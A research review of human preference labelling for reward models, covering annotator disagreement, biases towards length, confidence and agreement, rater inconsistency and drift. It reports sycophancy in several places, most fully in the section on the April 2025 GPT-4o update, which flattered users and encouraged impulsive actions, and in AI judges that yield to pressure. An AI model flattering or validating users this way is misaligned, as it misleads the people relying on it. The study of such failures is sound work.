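*Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on annotator disagreement, groups the causes into the material (an ambiguous text, for example), the task (unclear instructions or a poor interface) and the annotators themselves. These causes interact. For example, annotators from different backgrounds may read an ambiguous sentence differently. The survey also distinguishes random variation from systematic variation, which a model could learn to predict.

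Zhang and colleagues read samples of pairs on which annotators disagreed and assigned each pair one or more of ten causes, to find out which causes matter most in preference data. The table lists eight of the ten.

| Apparent cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| A request with several valid readings | 20% | 22% |
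| Taste in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |
| One answer complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |

"Errors" here means mistakes by the AI model that some annotators missed or considered less serious than others did. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement reflects individual preferences, not annotators' errors. The table partly supports this, since matters of style dominate both columns. But the researchers inferred the causes of disagreement from the text of the answers, and they agreed only moderately with one another (kappas of 0.59 and 0.58).

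Their data also cannot distinguish lasting preferences from temporary ones. Annotators may contradict themselves almost as often as they contradict each other. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants preferred the same answer in only 68% of 75 comparisons repeated after three days.

### How much does an annotator's background explain?

Zhang and colleagues cite earlier research showing that judgements of offensive language and social acceptability vary with a person's background and identity. This may help explain why annotators disagree about refusals. For ordinary requests, the evidence suggests that disagreement comes more from individual taste.

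In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) used Community Alignment, a dataset that draws annotators from five countries and records who gave each label. They estimated each answer feature's average effect on preferences and how much that effect varied between annotators. Annotators differed most over whether an answer used paragraphs or bulleted lists. Most preferred lists, but an estimated 18% preferred paragraphs. The effect of this feature varied almost twice as much between annotators as that of the next most divisive feature, which also concerned format.

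Movva and colleagues found that preferences varied with country, gender and politics. But even when groups clearly differ, group membership can explain very little of the variation in individual labels. Suppose 55% of one group and 45% of another, equally large group prefer an answer. With enough labels the difference would be unmistakable, but group membership would account for only 1% of the variance in the labels.

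Knowing an individual's taste may not help much either. Movva and colleagues used 16 of each annotator's conversations to adjust their predictions for that person's taste in lists and paragraphs. This raised a standard measure of predictive accuracy by about 1.1%, a small but statistically significant gain. The gain might have been larger if they had personalised features other than format, but they avoided this partly because tailoring political content to each user could create echo chambers.

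An annotator's background can affect their labels only through features that differ between the answers. Movva and colleagues compared Community Alignment with PRISM, a dataset whose annotators received the same instruction to start conversations about values. PRISM's answers came from 21 models and differed mainly in style and in whether they engaged with the topic. Community Alignment's answers came from one model, prompted to produce four answers expressing diverse values, and differed more in content. If annotators in the two datasets express different preferences, the reason may be the answers they were shown rather than their backgrounds.

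### Biases that agreement hides

A preference for longer answers appeared early in RLHF research. The models in the 2020 summarisation project learned to write longer summaries, which can cover more of the original post. Controlling for length reduced the preference for the models' summaries over human-written ones by about five percentage points, but annotators still chose the larger model's summaries about 65% of the time. The reward model exaggerated the preference for length. When an edit improved a summary by shortening it, people preferred the edited version 76% of the time, but the larger reward model only 63%. Length was also the most common cause of disagreement in Zhang and colleagues' table, so a minority of annotators want shorter answers even though the average preference is for longer ones.

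Confidence is harder to study because confident answers may really be better. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) therefore varied confidence by instructing language models to answer either cautiously or authoritatively. Annotators did not see these instructions. One group of crowdworkers scored overall quality, a second marked errors, and a third rated how assertive each answer sounded. Since the instructions might have changed the true number of errors, the researchers also checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves.

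The crowdworkers missed factual errors, especially in assertive answers. They also marked more factual errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, whereas the researchers found fewer in the cautious answers. Hosking and colleagues excluded refusals from these comparisons because the cautious instruction had raised the refusal rate from 3.5% to 24%. The main weakness is that the researchers acted as the experts while knowing their own hypothesis, and they acknowledge that their ratings were not strictly unbiased.

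Perceived assertiveness had a correlation of 0.68 with overall quality scores, but this doesn't show that tone caused the higher scores, because annotators may also perceive good answers as more assertive. A separate check suggests that overall impressions do affect specific judgements. Hosking and colleagues showed annotators answers written for a different question. Annotators correctly rated these lower more than 97% of the time, but also marked them as less factually accurate, although the instructions asked them to judge accuracy regardless of the question.

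In other data from the same paper, refusals lowered the overall score more than any other fault, and factual errors lowered it much less. A single preference label may therefore contain little information about accuracy, even when the annotator has noticed the errors.

Researchers can also use the data to find which features to examine. Movva and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that represents the difference between two answers using a few features at a time, and had a language model describe each feature. They estimated how much each feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred, holding the difference in length constant. These features captured about two-thirds of the predictive signal available to a reward model.

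On Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors vote between two models' answers, headings, lists and bold text raised an answer's win rate by 19 percentage points, and refusing a request lowered it by 31. In HH-RLHF, a dataset that Anthropic collected from crowdworkers, expressing uncertainty or deflecting the question lowered the win rate by 14 points. In Community Alignment, using paragraphs instead of bullet points lowered it by 48 points.

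Some of these preferences reversed between datasets. For example, flippant jokes helped an answer on Reddit and Chatbot Arena but hurt it in HH-RLHF. High agreement within one workforce therefore does not show that other people share its preferences.

The estimates are correlations, and a feature's label can mislead. In Community Alignment, answers that emphasised sustainability did 34 points worse. Movva and colleagues read the examples and found that sustainability was irrelevant to the questions. Hostility to environmentalism is an unlikely explanation, since most of the annotators placed themselves at the political centre or on the left. Even so, a reward model could learn to penalise the topic where it is relevant.

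### Do annotators prefer answers that agree with the user?

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) examined the helpfulness comparisons in HH-RLHF. It described each pair of answers with 23 features and used a Bayesian logistic regression to estimate how much each feature predicted the annotator's choice when the others were equal. Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently among the most predictive features. The regression predicted 71.3% of choices in held-out data, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model, so the features left out little that a reward model could use.

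This finding does not show whether annotators reward flattery, because users are often right. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a study from Meta, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) used a language model to judge whether each user's claim was valid and how far each answer endorsed it. The model's judgments agreed with the majority of human judges on 92% of 299 test items.

| Dataset | Preferred answer more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Gap |
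|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 |

The ties make the gaps look smaller because they are pairs where agreement could not have influenced the choice. Without them, the more agreeable answer won 59% of the time in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and 52% in Community Alignment. This bias is modest in the labels, but optimisation can amplify it.

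Many of the positive gaps appeared where agreement was appropriate, such as when a user made a valid factual claim. The datasets differed more on claims that called for correction. For invalid moral or interpersonal claims, the gap was +23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, +3.4 in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment. Bhattacharjee and colleagues argue that these results weaken the simple account that annotators generally prefer agreement and so teach models to flatter. They do, but the Chatbot Arena figure also shows a strong preference for validation where validation may do harm.

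The two studies also measure different things. The 2023 regression controlled for other features, while these gaps are raw differences. An agreeable answer may win because it is also clearer or more complete, or lose because it is worse in other ways, so annotators could prefer agreement itself even if the raw gap is near zero.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that datasets differ partly because their annotators had different roles. Visitors to Chatbot Arena vote for the answer they personally like, HH-RLHF's crowdworkers judged as if they had written the request, and Community Alignment's annotators may have thought more about values. Even if a dataset rewards agreement only with valid claims, a reward model trained on it may learn the broader rule that agreement is good.

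### The ChatGPT update of April 2025

A 2025 update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, shows how user ratings can mislead a developer at several stages. OpenAI rolled out the update on 24 and 25 April. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as expected and changed its system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

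According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the GPT‑4o update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It acknowledged that user feedback can favour agreeable answers. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

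User ratings also influenced the decision to release the update. OpenAI tested it on a small number of users and measured their ratings, their choices in side-by-side comparisons and how they used the product. These users seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no evaluation for sycophancy in its release process and chose to trust the positive results, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

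The trial could not independently check the new reward, because both largely measured whether people liked an answer at the time. If an answer pleased someone at first but harmed them later, neither measure would record the harm.

The case is weaker evidence about how much the ratings contributed, because OpenAI had also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, and said each change might have played a part. It described its explanation as an early assessment and did not publish a test that removed only the ratings.

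### What one reward model learns from a divided population

Even unbiased, attentive and consistent annotators may want different things, but standard training still gives each answer a single score. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out what that score represents. They use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a label but is missing from the reward model's input. Examples include the annotator's identity and the date, so drift is also a form of hidden context.

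Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, when there is hidden context, the Bradley-Terry method ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that here ranks each answer by its average chance of beating the others. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons, with every pair appearing equally often, and a reward model that can give any answer any score.

In a hypothetical case, 60% of annotators rank three answers to a question in the order A, B, C, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A.

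| Answer | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% | 1.24 |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% | 1.55 |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% | 0 |

A wins a majority against each of the other answers, but B has the highest Borda count and the highest fitted score. The reward model predicts that 42% of annotators prefer A to B, whereas 60% actually do.

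B wins because every annotator prefers it to C. If the developer had collected comparisons only between A and B, A would have scored higher. The result can thus depend on how often the developer includes an answer that hardly anyone would want the model to give.

Whether B is the better choice depends on how strongly people prefer one answer to another, which these comparisons do not reveal. Suppose the majority values A, B and C at 1, 0.9 and 0, while the minority values them at 0, 1 and 0.1. B is then a good compromise, with an average value of 0.94 compared with 0.60 for A. But if the majority's values are 1, 0.1 and 0, and the minority's are 0.9, 1 and 0.95, every annotator would make the same choices, yet A would average 0.96 and B only 0.46. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove more generally that when context is hidden, no method that uses only comparisons can always recover the ranking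 by average value.

Their own example is an assistant that advises college applicants. Most of its users come from high-income families and prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. Training on their feedback makes the assistant mention the grant less often, which helps most users slightly but badly harms the few who need it. An annotator's background might explain little of the variation across a whole dataset but still determine how they answer a question like this one.

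Even when annotators disagree, the learned ranking can match the ranking by average value. Under mild conditions, this happens if individual differences add independent noise with the same distribution to the value of every answer. Borda counts give less weight than averages to extreme preferences. This protects the model from a small group with dangerous tastes, but it also disadvantages a small group with urgent needs.

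In practice, a developer has few labels for any one pair of answers, so the reward model must generalise from similar answers. In *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, a review of machine-learned methods for collective decisions, An and Du (2026) note that preference training can apply a voting rule even when its designers intend to take no position on how to combine preferences. Annotators who understood the rule might misreport their preferences to influence the result.

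Zhang and colleagues tested whether ordinary reward models give two answers similar scores when annotators disagree about them, as a cautious model would. They measured how well the score differences separated strongly divided pairs from the rest, on a scale where chance gives 0.5. A Bradley-Terry model trained on MultiPref scored 0.458 when it used majority votes and 0.438 when it used every annotator's label. Including the dissenting labels made the model less confident on pairs where annotators agreed and did not help it identify the pairs where they disagreed.

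### Is disagreement an error or useful information?

Treating disagreement as error fits factual questions best, because they have correct answers. Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers missed mistakes that closer checking revealed, and they agreed less about factual errors than about refusals, which are easier to spot. They also shared a trust in confident answers, which a majority vote would not correct. The workshop paper *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback* proposes adjusting the Bradley-Terry model for how reliably an annotator can judge a given answer. In a test where annotators were likely to be unreliable, the adjusted model gave more weight to factual accuracy than existing methods did.

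The case for keeping information about disagreement is stronger for style and creative writing. Zhang and colleagues used all the annotators' labels to train a reward model that predicts a range of scores for each answer. On MultiPref, it predicted annotators' choices as well as the ordinary model did and was better at identifying pairs that annotators disagreed on, scoring 0.615 compared with 0.458, though 0.615 is still far from reliable.

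Movva and colleagues reversed the labels on up to 1,000 Chatbot Arena pairs in which voters had chosen an unsafe answer over a refusal. A reward model trained on the edited data scored 46.2% on a safety test, up from 8.9%, with no measurable loss in its other abilities. Random guessing would score 25%. The voters may have accurately reported what they wanted, in which case their labels were wrong only by the standard of the developer's safety policy, which the test shares.

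Siththaranjan and colleagues found a similar conflict within HH-RLHF, where some annotators judged helpfulness and others judged harmlessness. They tested reward models on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. A model trained only on harmlessness labels preferred the harmful answer 3.7% of the time, while one trained on both sets did so 25.1% of the time. Predicting a range of scores for each answer did not help by itself, and in one version the rate rose to 32.1%. It fell to 13.4% when the researchers ranked answers by the low end of the range, which penalized answers with conflicting labels.

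Disagreement is also informative when a request is ambiguous. If half the annotators read a request one way and half the other, the model could ask the user which meaning they intended. However, Movva and colleagues estimate that HH-RLHF annotators tend to favour direct advice over clarifying questions, by seven percentage points. An AI judge that Zhang and colleagues tested had a similar bias. On ambiguous requests, it gave clarifying questions an average of 6.94 out of 10, compared with 8.48 for answers that covered several interpretations.

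## Does the same annotator give the same answer twice?

Annotators often give a different answer the second time. In the few studies that asked them to choose between fixed answers and later repeated the question, they changed between a fifth and a third of their choices. This does not show that their standards had drifted, because a person who slightly prefers one answer will sometimes pick the other. To recognise drift, a developer first needs to know how often annotators change their answers when their standards stay the same.

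### Ordinary inconsistency and drift

Test-retest agreement is the share of items on which an annotator gives the same answer on two occasions. Suppose an annotator chooses the more confident of two answers with probability p, independently each time. Their test-retest agreement is then p² + (1 − p)². At p = 0.8 it is 68%, and the annotator switches from the more confident answer to the less confident one on 16% of items and in the opposite direction on another 16%. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* also found 68% agreement for preferences repeated after three days.

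Now suppose the annotator drifts, and p falls to 0.7 by the second occasion. They switch away from the confident answer on 24% of items and towards it on 14%. Test-retest agreement drops only from 68% to 62%, but the gap between the two directions grows from zero to ten points, which is exactly the size of the drift. This holds in general, because for a change from p to p′

p(1 − p′) − (1 − p)p′ = p − p′

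The direction of the changes is therefore much more informative than their number. Small drifts are still hard to detect. If annotators change 26% of their answers, the net change over 200 repeated items has a standard error of about 3.6 percentage points. Detecting a shift of three points, the size in Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's example, would take more than 1,000 repeated items.

Test-retest agreement also limits how often different people can agree. Two annotators who each choose the confident answer 80% of the time will agree on 68% of items, the same rate at which each agrees with themselves. If their leanings differ, they will usually agree less. As long as answers are independent draws from fixed probabilities, average agreement between people cannot exceed average test-retest agreement, and the gap between these averages measures how much people differ.

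### What happens when annotators see an item again

In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023) had crowdworkers label 200 short texts twice, two weeks apart. The texts covered four tasks, including textual entailment (whether one statement follows from another) and anaphora (here, whether an expression refers to something). Of the 30 people who started, 16 completed both rounds.

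| Task | Two people agreed | One person agreed with themselves | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive language | 68.3% | 74.4% | 6.1 |
| Sentiment | 63.6% | 69.2% | 5.6 |
| Textual entailment | 58.6% | 72.6% | 14.0 |
| Anaphora | 76.2% | 80.5% | 4.3 |
| All tasks | 66.7% | 74.2% | 7.5 |

Two people disagreed on 33.3% of items, but a single person changed their own answer on 25.8%. By the reasoning above, more than three-quarters of the disagreement would have remained even if everyone had the same leanings. People differed most on textual entailment, which researchers usually consider an objective task.

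Even the most consistent person repeated only 81.5% of their answers, so a few careless workers do not explain the result. But the rates probably overstate ordinary inconsistency, because Abercrombie and colleagues chose texts on which earlier annotators had disagreed. They also hoped that comparing the two kinds of agreement would separate subjective items from ambiguous ones, but it did not. The researchers who classified the items often disagreed, and their classifications did not predict either kind of agreement.

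Two earlier studies in their review found that people's ratings became less consistent as the interval between them grew, over a few days in one study and between one week and one month in the other. Drift could cause this, but so could memory, if people at first repeat answers they remember and later have to judge again from scratch.

We need the direction of the changes to tell these apart, but the main results in *Consistency is Key* do not give it. *How Reliable is AI-Generated Audio Description?* (2026) allows a rough check. Experts tagged errors in AI-written descriptions of video, then tagged 90 of the descriptions again. The published counts and rates imply that the experts dropped the eight most common Italian tags 63 times on the second pass and added them 66 times, so the changes were frequent but nearly balanced. For the two most common German tags, the experts dropped 17 and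 added only 4.

The German sample is small, and a difference in attention could explain the result as well as a change in standards could. Still, the German tags had higher test-retest kappas (0.45 and 0.63) than most of the Italian ones, so a developer who looked only at kappa would have wrongly worried about Italian instead of German.

Some judgements are much more stable. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two answers were on a five-point scale, then rated some pairs again after a long delay, with the answers in reverse order. Every repeated rating was within one point of the original, while random scores would be that close about half the time. The same annotators agreed only modestly with each other about how similar the answers were in meaning, so they seem to have had stable but different views. A one-point change could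 still reverse a preference between two close answers.

Two annotators can agree with each other more than either agrees with their own earlier answers, because annotators can change together. For *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), annotators scored how subjective each text was. Their first scores for 250 of the texts were almost unrelated, with no correlation above 0.24 in absolute value. When two of them scored these texts again, their new scores had a correlation of 0.678, higher than the correlation between either person's old and new scores. Part of the increase may be due to the choice of texts, some of which had initial scores more than 50 points apart. But the two annotators had evidently moved towards a shared standard, and someone who saw only the second-round scores could not have told that the standard was new.

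Developers rarely measure how consistently an annotator answers the same question. Abercrombie and colleagues searched an archive of more than 80,000 papers on language processing and found only 56 that reported this consistency, and very few of the practitioners interviewed for *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) had measured it. Asking annotators to label items again costs money, and *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) warns that the extra work can make them careless or lead them to lower their standards as they tire.

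### Are unstable answers preferences at all?

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that some labels do not express a preference. They draw on survey research dating back to the 1960s, which found that people often answer questions they have no opinion about and may answer differently when asked again.

Researchers searched PRISM for cases where one person had scored the same model's identical answer to the same prompt more than once. They kept the 44 cases in which the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100 and sorted them into four types.

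| Type | Meaning | Example | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The annotator has no view but must answer | A polite reply to "Hello" scored 10, 50 and 100 | 25 |
| Constructed preference | The annotator forms a view on the spot from whatever comes to mind | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model scored 87 and 54 | 14 |
| Measurement artefact | The annotator misunderstands the task or is not paying attention | A reply that merely repeated the prompt scored 47 and 1 | 4 |
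| Genuine preference | The annotator has a real view, which may still be unsettled | A reply agreeing with a political statement scored 63 and 85 | 1 |

Each type needs a different remedy. Ghafouri and colleagues would discard non-attitudes or give them less weight, ask better questions where people construct preferences, and fix the task where it confuses annotators. They would use methods that represent several points of view only for genuine disagreements.

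The counts do not show how common each type is. The table includes only cases where the score changed a lot, so it leaves out the stable answers, where most genuine preferences would appear. The researchers also inferred each type from the content, and called a case a non-attitude if they could not think of a plausible preference about it. They could have missed a real preference, since someone who scored a greeting 10 may have been comparing it with a warmer one.

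Their second dataset, PluriHarms, contains ratings from 0 to 100 of how harmful requests to an AI model are. They found seven pairs of similar requests and counted people as inconsistent if they rated the two requests at least 15 points apart. This happened in 240 of 673 cases, or 36%. However, the researchers judged that one request was more harmful than the other in four of the seven pairs. By the definitions in their appendix, about 106 of the 240 differences were in the direction they considered correct, so the 36% overstates inconsistency.

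The other three pairs, which they considered equivalent, provide a better test. About 17% of the rating differences on these pairs exceeded 30 points. On two requests for help finding security flaws in an app, 22% of people gave ratings more than 30 points apart, but the differences largely cancelled out, and the averages were 48.2 and 49.3. On two requests for instructions to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems, 24% gave ratings that far apart, and the averages were 79.6 and 64.7. Collecting more ratings would remove the effect of instability in the first case, but in the second the average would still depend on which wording the developer had used, assuming the two requests really are equivalent.

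### Does removing inconsistent annotators remove a bias?

Ghafouri and colleagues claim that removing inconsistent annotators from PluriHarms reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of requests and moved average ratings by about 13 points. If so, inconsistency would bias the labels as well as add noise. The claim depends on how they measured inconsistency.

They grouped requests by theme, such as self-harm or privacy, rather than repeating items, and calculated how much each person's ratings varied within a theme. They divided this by the variation they would expect in random groups of that person's ratings. A low ratio means the person rates requests on the same theme similarly.

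By this measure, the less consistent half of annotators gave harm ratings averaging 13.19 points lower than the more consistent half. The abstract presents this as the effect of removing the less consistent half, but if both halves rated the same requests, removing it would raise the overall average by only half as much, or about 6.6 points. The 18.6% is also hard to trace. In the appendix, Ghafouri and colleagues simulate panels of five annotators and find that the majority verdict changes on 17 requests when they draw only from the more consistent half, and on 11 when they draw only from the less consistent half. Some verdicts could change by chance in such small panels, so a fair comparison would also remove half the annotators at random.

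A larger problem is that the ratio can penalise careful judgement. Suppose one annotator rates every self-harm request 90 and every privacy request 30. Another judges by purpose, rating malicious requests 90 and innocent ones 10 in both themes. With equal numbers of requests in each theme, half of them innocent, the first annotator has a ratio of zero and an average rating of 60, while the second has a ratio of about one and an average of 50. The second looks inconsistent and permissive, even if both would give exactly the same ratings a month later. Removing people like the second would leave a pool of annotators who judge requests by topic instead of purpose.

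Real inconsistency could also produce the lower ratings. Random answers on a scale from 0 to 100 average 50, so an annotator who thinks a request deserves an 80 but answers at random a third of the time will give it an average of 70. The same annotator would give a harmless request an average of 20 instead of 5. Existing data could help show which explanation is right. Inconsistent annotators should rate harmless requests as more harmful than other people do if noise is responsible, but no more harmful if they come from a more permissive population.

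Ghafouri and colleagues found that age, politics and other personal characteristics explained almost none of the differences in the ratio, so filtering probably does not just remove one demographic group. It could still select for a particular standard of harm, because people with the same background can have different standards. Even if it does, the results do not show that the remaining annotators are more accurate. Ghafouri and colleagues say they do not know whether filtering would improve a reward model.

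### When people do not notice that their choice has changed

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested more directly how firmly annotators hold to their own choices, using a method from psychology called choice blindness. In the original experiments, people chose the more attractive of two photographed faces. The researchers then secretly handed them the other photograph and asked them to explain their choice, and most did not notice the swap.

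Wu recruited 50 people on the crowdworking platform Prolific and gave each 20 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF. After some choices, Wu showed them one answer on a new page, under the heading "You selected this response as the better one", and asked for a reason. On four of the 20 trials, this was the answer they had rejected. The page did not show the other answer or whether the displayed one had been on the left or the right.

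People objected to only 18 of the 200 swaps, so 91% went unchallenged (95% confidence interval 86% to 94%). Thirty-nine of the 50 people objected to none. In the 182 unchallenged cases, the written reason fitted the original answer 69 times and the swapped answer 42 times, and was too vague to match to either 71 times. Nine of the people who never objected described the manipulation in a questionnaire afterwards, so some may have noticed but stayed silent.

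These results do not mean that 91% of preference labels are wrong, because each person chose before the swap and an ordinary labelling system would have recorded that choice. Someone who missed the swap could still prefer the same answer every time. They may have forgotten its wording, or trusted the page more than their memory. Detecting a swap would not prove that a preference was stable either, since a person can remember a choice they made at random a moment earlier. Wu did not ask anyone to choose from the same pair again, and lists test-retest stability as future work.

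The results make written reasons weaker evidence, because a sensible explanation does not confirm that the annotator chose the recorded answer. If a software fault reversed some choices, annotators might not report it. Earlier choice-blindness research also found that people's later choices between faces shifted towards the one they wrongly believed they had chosen, so showing annotators an incorrect record could change their later labels.

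**AI judges.** Wu also tested 15 language models, including GPT-4o-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1. Each model compared two answers and explained its choice, then received a message calmly stating that it had made the opposite choice. Nine models accepted this false statement in at most 1.5% of trials, and the other six in 4% to 33%. Unlike the human participants, the models still had both answers and their own explanation in the conversation. When Wu had them choose without explaining, four models accepted the false statement significantly more often. DeepSeek-R1's rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%.

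The models were much easier to persuade than to mislead. When Wu correctly stated a model's choice but said the other answer was much better and asked it to reconsider, the typical model changed its choice 91.4% of the time. This figure covers 13 models because a coding error affected the other two. A developer who replaces people with AI judges may therefore trade one kind of instability for another, although an automated labelling system doesn't have to challenge the judge's choices.

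### Can an unstable choice still be a valid one?

The Bradley-Terry model treats each choice as a random draw, so it allows annotators to give different answers to the same comparison. Someone who chooses one answer 75% of the time will contradict themselves on 37.5% of repeats, but their choices correctly indicate a weak preference, with a score difference of 1.10. On this view, instability reflects the strength of a preference, and a single label from each of many people is enough to measure that strength.

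Ghafouri and colleagues accept this reply for many constructed preferences, where people weigh legitimate considerations differently on different occasions. They argue that it fails when there is no preference to measure, or when choices depend on something irrelevant, such as wording or the order of the answers.

Coin-flip answers, the first exception, do limited damage in pairwise data. Like random slips, they pull preferences towards 50% but leave the better answer ahead. Wu's experiments with reward models are consistent with this. Reversing a random 30% of the HH-RLHF training labels lowered the smaller model's accuracy by only 4.5 percentage points, although reversing about 16% halved the average gap between its scores for preferred and rejected answers.

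Wu did far more damage by reversing the labels on the 30% of pairs where the model's scores were closest, and argues that real instability is concentrated on such pairs. That is probably true, but annotators with no preference would reverse only about half of those labels. Wu reversed all of them, which amounts to a consistent preference for the worse answer.

The second exception is more serious, because random draws represent only the conditions in which annotators make them. A developer can randomise the order of the answers and vary the wording of the instructions, but conditions that change during the work are harder to balance. If an annotator prefers the more detailed answer 60% of the time when fresh and 40% when tired, each choice is a valid sample of their preference at that moment, but the labels they give when tired will teach the reward model the opposite ranking from the labels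 they give when fresh.

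## How do annotators' standards change as they work?

Annotators' standards change as they work. The best-measured changes are small, mostly concern severity, and often differ in direction from one person to the next. There is much less evidence about criterion drift, which matters more for preference labels. The longest record comes from examination boards, which need many markers to hold one standard for weeks, and from researchers who train observers to record behaviour.

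### What exam marking reveals about severity

Examination researchers use the many-facet Rasch model to separate a marker's severity from the quality of the work. *Investigating the accuracy of adjusting for examiner differences*, a study of clinical exams, gives it in a simple form. For two adjacent scores, k − 1 and k,

log(P_k / P_(k−1)) = B − D − C − F_k

Here B is the candidate's ability, D is the difficulty of the task, C is the examiner's severity, and F_k is the difficulty of moving from score k − 1 to score k. A severe examiner lowers the odds of the higher score by the same factor for every candidate. The model can estimate severity only if examiners share some candidates or receive them at random. Otherwise a severe examiner with average candidates looks the same as an average examiner with weak ones.

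Uto (2022), in *A Bayesian many-facet Rasch model with Markov modeling for rater severity drift*, describes how researchers have added time:

log(P_k / P_(k−1)) = 1.7 · (θ − β_i − β_r − β_t − d_k)

The terms θ, β_i, β_r and d_k correspond to B, D, C and F_k, and 1.7 is a conventional scaling constant. The new term, β_t, is the average severity of all raters at time t, so this version detects only drift that raters share. Researchers track individual raters by replacing β_r + β_t with β_rt, a separate severity for each rater at each time. Uto's own version also assumes that a rater's severity at one time is probably close to their severity at the time before, and estimates how much each rater's severity tends to change.

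Uto tested the model on essays by 134 Japanese university students. Ten raters scored every essay on a five-category scale over four days. They each scored a quarter of the essays per day, in a different random order for each rater. The table shows the estimated severity of four raters and the average for all ten. Higher numbers mean harsher scoring.

| Rater | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Day 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
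| Rater 4 | −0.58 | −0.94 | −0.56 | −0.36 |
| Rater 6 | 0.44 | 0.15 | −0.02 | 0.05 |
| Rater 8 | 0.17 | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.35 |
| Rater 9 | −0.71 | −0.71 | −0.68 | −0.72 |
| Average of all ten | −0.29 | −0.34 | −0.33 | −0.31 |

Rater 6 became 0.46 more lenient between the first and third days, which raises the log-odds of the higher of two adjacent scores by 0.78 (0.46 × 1.7). An essay that had an even chance of a 3 or a 4 on day one would get the 4 about 69% of the time on day three. Rater 4 also changed a lot, becoming more lenient and then more severe. The other eight raters moved by 0.20 or less over the four days.

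The raters drifted in different directions, so their average severity hardly changed, which makes this a benign case of drift. Lasting differences between raters were also larger than the drift. Averaged over the four days, the harshest and most lenient raters were 1.28 apart. Ten raters are too few to establish how common drift is, and the model's assumption that severity changes gradually may have hidden some real changes.

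A shared drift can also be benign if it moves markers towards the right standard. *Changes in the severity of marking*, a 2009 University of Bristol report, used quality checks from a national English writing test in England. Markers scored sample scripts at intervals, and the researchers compared their scores with "true" marks set by an expert panel. Most changes in average severity were not statistically significant. On the shorter of two writing tasks, however, experienced markers had become a quarter of a mark more lenient by the fifth check, and new markers half a mark more lenient. Experienced markers had started 0.4 of a mark too harsh and new markers 0.9, so the drift made both groups more accurate.

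The markers knew they could lose their jobs over these checks, which may have made them more careful than usual. The checks also used small samples of scripts that were unlikely to be representative. The report is therefore better evidence of how markers work under inspection than of how they ordinarily work.

Drift between rounds of a test also seems small, at least in one large American programme. Measurement Inc.'s *A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program* reports that mathematics scoring was fairly stable and that scoring of short English answers became slightly harsher. Essay scoring became slightly harsher on some traits and moderately more lenient on others. The cumulative effect on a student's result was less than one point, on tests with score ranges of 432 to 582 points. Measurement Inc. is a scoring company, so it has an interest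 in finding that scores are stable.

Small average changes can hide larger individual ones. *Rater effects on essay scoring* (Leckie and Baird, 2011) examined severity drift among novice raters, experienced raters and team leaders who scored an English essay. The three groups had similar accuracy, which changed in similar ways over time, so experience evidently did not prevent drift. Individual raters' accuracy, however, varied significantly from one time to another.

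Supervisors' impressions are a poor substitute for such measurements. In *Marking consistency over time*, Pinot de Moira, Massey and colleagues (2002) describe a belief among senior examiners that marking gets worse as deadlines approach. They point out that supervisors are also busiest then and concentrate on the examiners who worry them most. If supervisors check a random sample of examiners in the first week and only the weakest in the last, accuracy will appear to fall even if no one's marking has changed. A developer who mainly audits annotators already under suspicion could make the same mistake.

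### When the work changes as well as the judge

Researchers who record behaviour call this problem observer drift. It is often harder to measure than drift in marking because the people being observed also change. *Assessing the Reliability of the Framework for Equitable and Effective Teaching* applied a Rasch model to supervisors' ratings of apprentice teachers over a year, with the evaluation occasion as one facet. If ratings rise between occasions, the supervisors may have become more lenient, or the apprentices may have become better teachers. Including the occasion in the model cannot separate these explanations unless supervisors also rate some fixed material, such as old recordings.

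The same problem arises when annotators rate successive versions of an AI model. Agreement between annotators would not show whether the answers or the standards had changed, because annotators' standards can shift together, as they did for the two who scored Estonian texts.

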